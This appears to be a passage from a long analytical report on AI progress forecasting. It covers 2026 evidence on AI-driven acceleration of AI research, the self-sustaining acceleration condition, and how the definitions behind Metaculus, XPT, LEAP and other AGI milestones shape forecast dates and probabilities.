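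Much also depends on what kind of work AI does well. It is strongest where it can easily test its results and keep correcting mistakes, such as when it builds an internal tool or writes a faster version of an experiment from an exact description. Most machine-learning research is different because it takes expensive experiments to check ideas or judgement to choose them. Redwood would therefore expect AI that excelled only at easily checked work to speed up research moderately before something else limited progress.

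The reply about computing power is strongest against AI that only supplies more labour. On elifland's stronger reading, AI matches the best expert at every task of one to ten hours, so it would also be very good at choosing experiments. A company that learned twice as much from each experiment would, in effect, have twice the computing power for research. Redwood thinks AI that used expensive experiments more efficiently than top human experts would speed up research massively and might automate it completely. Redwood also thinks this requires judgement at least as good as those experts', which seemed at least several years away at the rate AI was improving.

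Redwood does accept that weaker AI could bring large gains. Much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so AIs that work as very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still help a great deal if people supplied the ideas.

### What changed after AI passed ten hours

AI passed ten hours on METR's main measure in February 2026. If that were the kind of ten-hour AI the fivefold argument needs, companies should have been making much faster progress by the autumn, even allowing for limited computing power.

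AI is doing more of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work at the company its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That level accounted for less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

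Claude leading 26% of the work doesn't mean that it saves 26% of researchers' time. If it saved all the time people would have spent on that 26% and none on other work, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also saves time on work it doesn't lead, or lower, because someone has to supervise it. Anthropic used AI to help rate the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such ratings.

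Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts, but this differs from the 80% in the fivefold argument because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but nobody claims that research sped up by that much.

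OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Such tasks take more than ten hours, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help would not free 80% of anyone's time.

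OpenAI's researchers are nevertheless using AI far more. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which he guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures only AI use, so it can't show how much research output increased.

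Researchers have tried to measure the output directly with surveys. Anthropic's researchers estimated in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive, while a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report, METR questioned the company's staff surveys because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

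If computing power stayed the same, even a true fourfold gain in labour would raise research output to only 2.0 times its current level under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas formula and 1.6 times under the equal-weight CES formula. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. That finding fits both formulas if the fourfold estimate is somewhat too high. It is evidence against a fivefold increase in the rate of progress, but is consistent with AI making progress 50% faster.

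Benchmarks don't show a clear break either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in such results would be the clearest sign of an acceleration. Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024, about two years before ten-hour AI. Since then the pace has been fairly steady. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 in Epoch's trend since September 2024. The difference is small, but a boost to research in mid-2026 might not affect the scores until the models it helped create are released.

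METR's staff examined confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, but METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR warns that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. Outsiders know less, since CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public information on the subject comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

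### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A company that doubled its pace of research and kept it at that level would make two years of progress, at the old rate, every year, which is fast but isn't an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress speeds up without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, it happens if three numbers multiply to more than one:

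- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set it at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The authors have almost no direct evidence for it.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** When algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, AI gains about 6.5 points on the index.

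The missing number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the real effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Meeting the condition would have required around a tenfold gain over the 16 points. Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from staff surveys and covers only the human part of research. If labour has half the weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, research output has only doubled, a gain of about 4% per point.

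This result is uncertain because it depends on two assumed growth rates. The authors assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth once every stage of training is included. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% is already above it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would be over 20%.

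The authors also expect the effect of each point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them write in a note published by METR (2026) that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

An acceleration could also start and then run out of possible improvements. If the software that controls a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. METR ran a similar test using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the optimised program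 and up to $10,000 each, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimates, very uncertainly, that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

### What the evidence means for each kind of singularity

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei also called for regulation and a broader slowdown in the essay. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the year's data, because the research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

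Amodei and Naam can both be right, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. METR's note finds that some writers mean any feedback from AI to its own improvement, some mean feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean AI that improves itself without people. Amodei's statement is clearly true in the loosest sense, and the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI supports it. Anthropic's own index contradicts it if the term means improvement without people. Naam's evidence is about whether growth is speeding up, and it doesn't count against there being some feedback.

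Most of the 2026 evidence concerns the early stages of an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. It bears much less on Young's "godlike AGI", because AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrower kind of acceleration more likely in the near term. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further and argues that AI can't become good at solving problems in general without long, slow contact with the world where those problems arise. On that view, even a complete software explosion inside a data centre would not produce "godlike AGI" by itself.

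An economic singularity is even further away. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Growth of 30% a year would require a far larger change than these firms report, though executives might not foresee a sudden change.

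Forecasts of the more technical events vary just as widely. In August 2025, before AI had passed ten hours, METR published a pilot study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 8%. This event resembles Davidson's measure, and the two medians fall on either side of the 10 to 16% that follows from Young's numbers. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. That could happen without growth in effective compute tripling, if the new system were held back by the same shortage of computers as the researchers it replaced.

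## The AGI milestones that surveys and forecasting platforms use

One of Young's commenters explained their idea of the singularity partly by saying they thought Metaculus's question about AGI would have resolved by then. Metaculus has two such questions. In its list dated 26 October 2026, the median date is 3 September 2027 for the "first weakly general AI system" and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system". An expert panel with a different definition gives 2050. People quote all of these dates as forecasts of AGI, although an AI could pass one of the tests years before another.

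### The weakly general AI question

The easier of the two questions originally had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

First, the system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The test has to meet the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, which an annual chatbot contest offered for years but no program won. The system also has to score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which readers need everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

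The third requirement is to score at or above the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data can include fewer than ten SAT exams. Finally, it must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

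Under the "single system" rule, a developer can't qualify by joining four specialised programs together. The AI should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects it sees while it plays a game.

School mathematics is no longer a serious obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet and to check, because developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text and rarely publish a full list of it. A model far better at mathematics than any student could still break this rule, and nobody outside the company might be able to tell whether it had.

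Bettors have worried more about the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which stood at 29% at one point, one person bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. A company has little commercial reason to teach its best model the game, so the question could stay open only because nobody has run the test.

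Someone who takes "AGI" to mean a machine that can do most people's jobs would learn little from the result, because an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do a junior developer's job for a week. An AI that does that job well could also fail to meet the conditions because it can't play a video game well enough.

A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough, even without a demonstration. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the vote comes much later.

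This backdating explains why the forecast includes dates that had already passed when Metaculus showed it. The middle half of the probability runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so forecasters were giving roughly a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already been public for at least a month.

### The first general AI question

The harder question describes abilities that "at least some humans" have, not those of a typical graduate. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the conditions in full.

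The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. It is "adversarial", meaning that the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. The system must also correctly answer at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one answer per problem. Finally, it must do well on questions that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from many academic and professional fields.

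The last condition requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.

Metaculus has made one of these conditions easier. In Manifold's copy, the AI needs to average 90% across the subjects in the question set and score at least 75% in each. By early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the average requirement remained. An AI that scored 91% in 56 of the 57 subjects and 40% in the other would average just over 90%, so it would meet the new condition but not the old one.

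This question probably remains open because of the model car requirement. Language models are among the best at answering questions and solving short programming problems relative to their other abilities, whereas METR's coffee-making estimate suggests that physical work is much harder for them. Even if AI could do all office work, the question would stay open until a robot could assemble a model car from the kit's instructions. People who think of AGI as a matter of thinking may find this condition irrelevant.

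Others think the question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suggests that a model might qualify even if it couldn't develop truly new abilities for itself. Bettors gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI. Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence of wider opinion.

The rules may also allow the question to resolve without a car. Manifold's copy lists three ways to settle it, "whichever comes first": a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts. The vote appears to be sufficient by itself here, whereas in the weakly general AI question it only settles disputes.

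### How the two dates have moved

Both questions were still open in late October 2026, but the forecast dates had changed a lot since July. The earliest figures below come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and those for early 2026 come from copies of Metaculus pages, including Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

| When forecasters gave the estimate | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
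|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Over four years, the forecast date for general AI has moved almost a decade closer, while the date for weakly general AI has barely changed, even though models improved enormously. Forecasters on the weakly general question may mostly be guessing when someone will attempt the Atari game, rather than when AI will be capable enough.

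Between July and October 2026, the first date moved about a year earlier and the second about two years earlier. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in that period may be the reason, but the list of forecasts doesn't record why people changed their minds.

Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect AGI to cause an economic singularity soon after it arrives. They expect world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4% to 11.6%, though only 35 people had answered that question. Growth of 7.4% would be more than double the recent rate, but even the top of the range is far below 30%, the usual threshold for an economic singularity.

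### The superintelligence question

Metaculus forecasters predict how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may design a separate robot or program for each task. If it lacks an ability, it still qualifies if it can learn or invent that ability in less than seven days.

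The median was 28.1 months in October 2026, down from 32.6 a year earlier. Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, about ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Taken literally, these medians imply that AI will be able to field a world-class football team before it can assemble a model car.

The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Adding two medians also doesn't give the median of the total. The middle range for the gap runs from about 8 months to almost 10 years, and because of this long late tail, a full calculation would probably give a later date. Even so, the two forecasts are in the wrong order, which matters when they are quoted together.

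The 28-month forecast also depends partly on how late forecasters expect the gap to start. If the Atari game delayed the first weakly general AI until 2029, work on superintelligence could continue in the meantime, so the gap could be very short even if progress were slow.

The question also doesn't require anyone to test the AI on all these tasks. It resolves according to "widespread media and historical consensus", which is one of the loosest methods in use, even though the definition is one of the strictest. One critic pointed out that journalists and historians could agree that superintelligence had arrived even if no occupation had been fully automated.

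### The tournament's intermediate version

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a four-month forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), but far fewer answered the questions about AI. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

Their question about "advanced AI" used criteria from both Metaculus questions. It combined the two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad question answering and APPS programming problems with *Montezuma's Revenge*, but left out the model car requirement. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

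Hadshar describes these criteria as stricter than those for weakly general AI and looser than those for general AI. That order is right overall but not guaranteed. The general AI question doesn't include *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system that built the car but had never played the game could meet the general AI definition and still fail a looser one.

### Whether forecasters answer the title

The question's conditions affect the forecasts only if forecasters read them. Some people complain that commentators misuse the Metaculus dates by quoting them as dates for "AGI", when they are forecasts of when AI will pass a particular list of tests. Others suspect that many forecasters read only the title and give a date for whatever AGI means to them. If so, the dates may be reasonable guides to opinion about AGI but poor forecasts of when the question will resolve.

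The XPT produced some evidence that labels affect forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 and defined that term as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. It also asked for the probability of the same growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the event is the same and has thirty more years to happen.

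The AI specialists nevertheless gave a median of 15% for transformative AI by 2070 and 5% for the growth by 2100. Among all experts the medians were 16% and 10%, and among superforecasters they were 3.8% and 3%. Only 23 AI specialists took part, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy, so they may have answered quickly. But their median was three times as high when the question used the label "transformative AI", which is a good reason to doubt that everyone forecasting AGI on Metaculus has criteria such as Winograd schemas in mind.

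Metaculus scores forecasters against the written conditions, which should encourage careful reading, but that incentive is probably weaker for a question that may not resolve for years. The site publishes one combined date, so it's hard to know how forecasters divide between the two groups.

### Definitions based on jobs

Some forecasters define AGI by the work it can do rather than by a list of tests. The definitions in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers cover every task or every occupation, while the one used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, covers only work that isn't mainly physical.

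*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) says that the panel's AGI has to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Another summary of the definition requires it to beat the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that was superb at everything except counselling might satisfy the first version but would fail the second.

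Both versions set a standard far above ordinary competence. Ninety per cent of accountants don't meet it in accounting, and no person meets it in a dozen professions at once. It is therefore closer to superintelligence than to what many readers understand by "human-level AI". It also doesn't require robotics, so it could be met while the general AI question on Metaculus was still open.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the expert median without the condition is later than 2050. Many people leave out the condition and shorten the result to "experts expect AGI in 2050".

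AI Futures' automated coder is a much narrower milestone. It is an AI that an AI company would keep even if that meant giving up its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median of mid 2028 comes from the group's April 2026 update, which Lee was still using in November.

This milestone is hard to settle because companies use engineers and AI together and never have to choose between them, not because AI lacks a particular ability. Observers would have to guess what a company would do or ask its managers. The milestone isn't a definition of AGI, since an AI could reach it and still be useless at law, teaching or choosing research directions. AI Futures uses it because automated coding could speed up the development of everything else.

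At the other extreme, a forecast may not define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with the words "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will grade this in a year's time. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

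### Scores and contracts

A definition of AGI can also measure partial progress. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The project's page lists no newer models.

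AIs with the same total can have very different abilities. One might score 90% because it has most of every ability, and another because it has no long-term memory but is perfect at the other nine abilities. The second would be like a brilliant colleague who forgets everything overnight. This is plausible because Hendrycks and colleagues found that storing long-term memories was a critical weakness in the models they tested.

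The date when AI reaches a full score depends on when it gains the last few points, just as the date on Metaculus depends on the hardest condition. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, AI would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But if many of those points depend on memory, progress on the abilities that improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is weak evidence of when AI will gain them.

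Contract definitions of AGI are different because payments depend on whether they have been met. Under the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI could declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the claim. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. The announcement gave no test for the panel to apply. The two companies can also renegotiate the contract, so a forecaster who relied on this definition would have to specify which version of the agreement counts.

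### The AGI claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide AGI had been created at about that time, possibly with this model, and that he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

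Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments with no written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an AI must explore each environment, work out how it behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. OpenAI announced that Astra had "saturated" it with a score of 99.9%.

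ARC Prize had measured both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next.

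The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. A forecasting question that set a threshold of 85% without naming a harness would have been impossible to settle, because Astra scored well above 85% with one harness and well below it with the other.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions as people did on average. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, arguing that its own puzzles are closed and deterministic (the same action always has the same result) and so don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

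Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not by itself meet any of the definitions of AGI in this section. The benchmark tests how efficiently an AI learns something new, which many people consider central to general intelligence, but not whether it can run a project, remember a client or build a model car. Seven weeks after the launch, both Metaculus questions were still open.

### Differences between the forecasters

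The gap between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050 can't be attributed to the definition alone, because different people made the two forecasts. The XPT shows how much the choice of forecasters can matter. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the first general AI was 2040, while the XPT superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060. The XPT's test is easier overall, but its date was twenty years later, so the definitions can't explain the difference.

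The groups also differ in how accurate their past forecasts were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' late dates less weight, although 18 months of results can't show who is right about the 2040s.

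Comparing answers from one group shows the definition's effect more clearly. The superforecasters who gave even odds of advanced AI by 2060 were part of a group that gave a median chance of only 13% for AGI by 2070, when AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Not everyone answered both questions, but the median for advanced AI was also 2060 among those who did. Changing the definition therefore lowered the probability from 50% to 13%, even with ten extra years.

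The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding. The order is partly a matter of judgement, especially for the automated coder, which requires great skill in a single field.

| Milestone | Main obstacle | Forecast | When forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | *Montezuma's Revenge*, the single-system rule and the limit on SAT exams | September 2027 | October 2026 |
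| Advanced AI (XPT) | The same game and a harder Turing test | Experts 2046, superforecasters 2060 | October 2022 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures) | Replacing every software engineer at an AI company | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Assembling a model car | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Long-term memory | None; GPT-5 scored 57% | – |
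| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's panel) | Beating top professionals across non-physical work | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AGI as a full substitute for labour (XPT survey) | Doing physical work too, and doing it cheaply | By 2070: superforecasters 13%, experts 25% | November 2022–February 2023 |
| Superintelligence (Metaculus) | Matching the best person at every task | About January 2030, from adding two medians | October 2026 |

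## Why wording changes the probability

A group of superforecasters gave even odds of "advanced AI" by 2060 but a median of only 13% for AGI by 2070. These forecasts are consistent because the second question described something much harder to build. Other gaps between forecasts are harder to defend. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, two groups of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like almost the same event. A change of wording can therefore move a probability because it describes a more or less likely event, or because the forecasters had no settled opinion.

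### Stricter definitions

If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more likely than the other. An AI that succeeds on at least 80% of month-long tasks also succeeds on at least 50% of them, so anyone who gives the 80% version a higher probability than the 50% version has made a mistake. How much lower the probability of the 80% version should be depends on what the forecaster believes about AI.

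This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Ana accepts METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, and she expects every time horizon to double every four months. Someone asks her how likely AI is to be able to "do tasks that take a person a month" by the end of 2028. A working month is 167 hours.

If the phrase means 50% success on software tasks, the horizon has to grow from 12 hours to 167, a factor of about 14. That takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months, so Ana expects it in May 2027. If it means 80% success, the horizon has to grow from 70 minutes to 10,020, a factor of 143. That takes 7.2 doublings, which moves the date to mid-2028. The phrase could also mean 80% success in a field where horizons are 50 times shorter than in software, which is within METR's range for visual computer use. The factor of 50 adds 5.6 doublings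 and moves the date to May 2030.

We can turn these dates into probabilities by assuming that Ana's uncertainty about each one follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. The end of 2028 is almost 20 months, or 1.65 standard deviations, after her date for 50% success on software. Because 95% of a bell curve lies below that point, her probability of AI reaching that success rate by then is 95%. The table also shows results for Ben, who accepts the same starting values but expects a doubling every seven months.

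| What "do month-long tasks" means | Doublings needed | Ana's date | Ana's chance by the end of 2028 | Ben's date | Ben's chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | 95% | April 2028 | 76% |
| Software, 80% success | 7.2 | Mid-2028 | 70% | April 2030 | 10% |
| A field 50 times harder, 80% success | 12.8 | May 2030 | 9% | July 2033 | Almost 0% |

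Ana's probability falls from 95% to 9% without any change in what she expects AI to be able to do. The loosest and strictest definitions are nine doublings apart, which she expects to take three years and Ben expects to take more than five. A stricter definition therefore adds more years for someone who expects slower progress.

The exact percentages depend on the bell curves. Ana should probably be less sure of a date in 2030 than of one in 2027, and if the standard deviation for the 2030 date were 24 months, her 9% would become 25%. The harder field, visual work, comes last here because Ana and Ben both believe that horizons for it are shorter. That order isn't logically necessary, since an AI could be good at visual work and bad at coding.

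Real forecasters also give later dates for stricter conditions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. For 99% of those tasks, the median forecast was a 50% chance within 50 years.

Answers about a singularity also vary with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them judged an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Their median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when asked what would happen within two years of machines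 being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median chance of 20% to explosive progress and 10% to AI vastly better than humans. Within 30 years of that point, the medians were 80% and 60%.

These answers don't contradict each other. An argument that something *could* happen may be correct even if it never does, and two years is much shorter than five. The survey's combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of reaching that point by 2027. Multiplying this by the 20% gives roughly a 2% chance of explosive progress by 2029 through that route, compared with Young's 10% for a singularity.

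### Long chains of conditions

Forecasters can also split a demanding event into steps and estimate the probability of each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI approximately as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

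Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
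| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of the difference between 0.4% and the judges' figures comes from the definition. The contest's wording is about what people could train AI to do, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to mean that the systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043. Without that requirement, mass production of chips matters much less, and perhaps the robots do too. But removing both steps raises the result only to 1.4%. The first three steps alone give 3.8%, which is well below 10%, so most of the disagreement with the judges was about how hard the technology would be.

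Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise the objection that long chains of probabilities push estimates down artificially. They write that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps that each have an 80% chance give only 11% overall, and the steps would have to average about 93% to reach 50%. Small errors also compound, so a forecaster who sets every step at 90% of its correct value ends up with about a third of the correct answer.

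An event that needs ten uncertain things to go right is unlikely, so breaking a forecast into many steps is only a problem if the steps are wrong. One common error is to overlook other routes to the same result. Another is to estimate each step as though the earlier ones hadn't happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but a single breakthrough would achieve both and neither can happen without it. The chance of both is then 50%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying the two.

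Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both errors. They kept the steps general so that several technical routes would fit, and they raised their estimate for chip production because a world close to AGI would invest far more in making chips. They also argue that some risks grow as AGI gets closer. For example, a country that sees a rival about to build AGI might go to war, and frightened voters might demand regulation.

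The 16% for running costs is the easiest step to question. It combines a very uncertain guess about how much computation AGI needs with an expectation that hardware will become no more than about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years. The paper argues that AI probably won't speed up hardware progress much. Someone who thinks it will should give this step a higher probability, because the step assumes that algorithms as good as those in the first two steps already exist. If the step were 80%, the total would be 2%.

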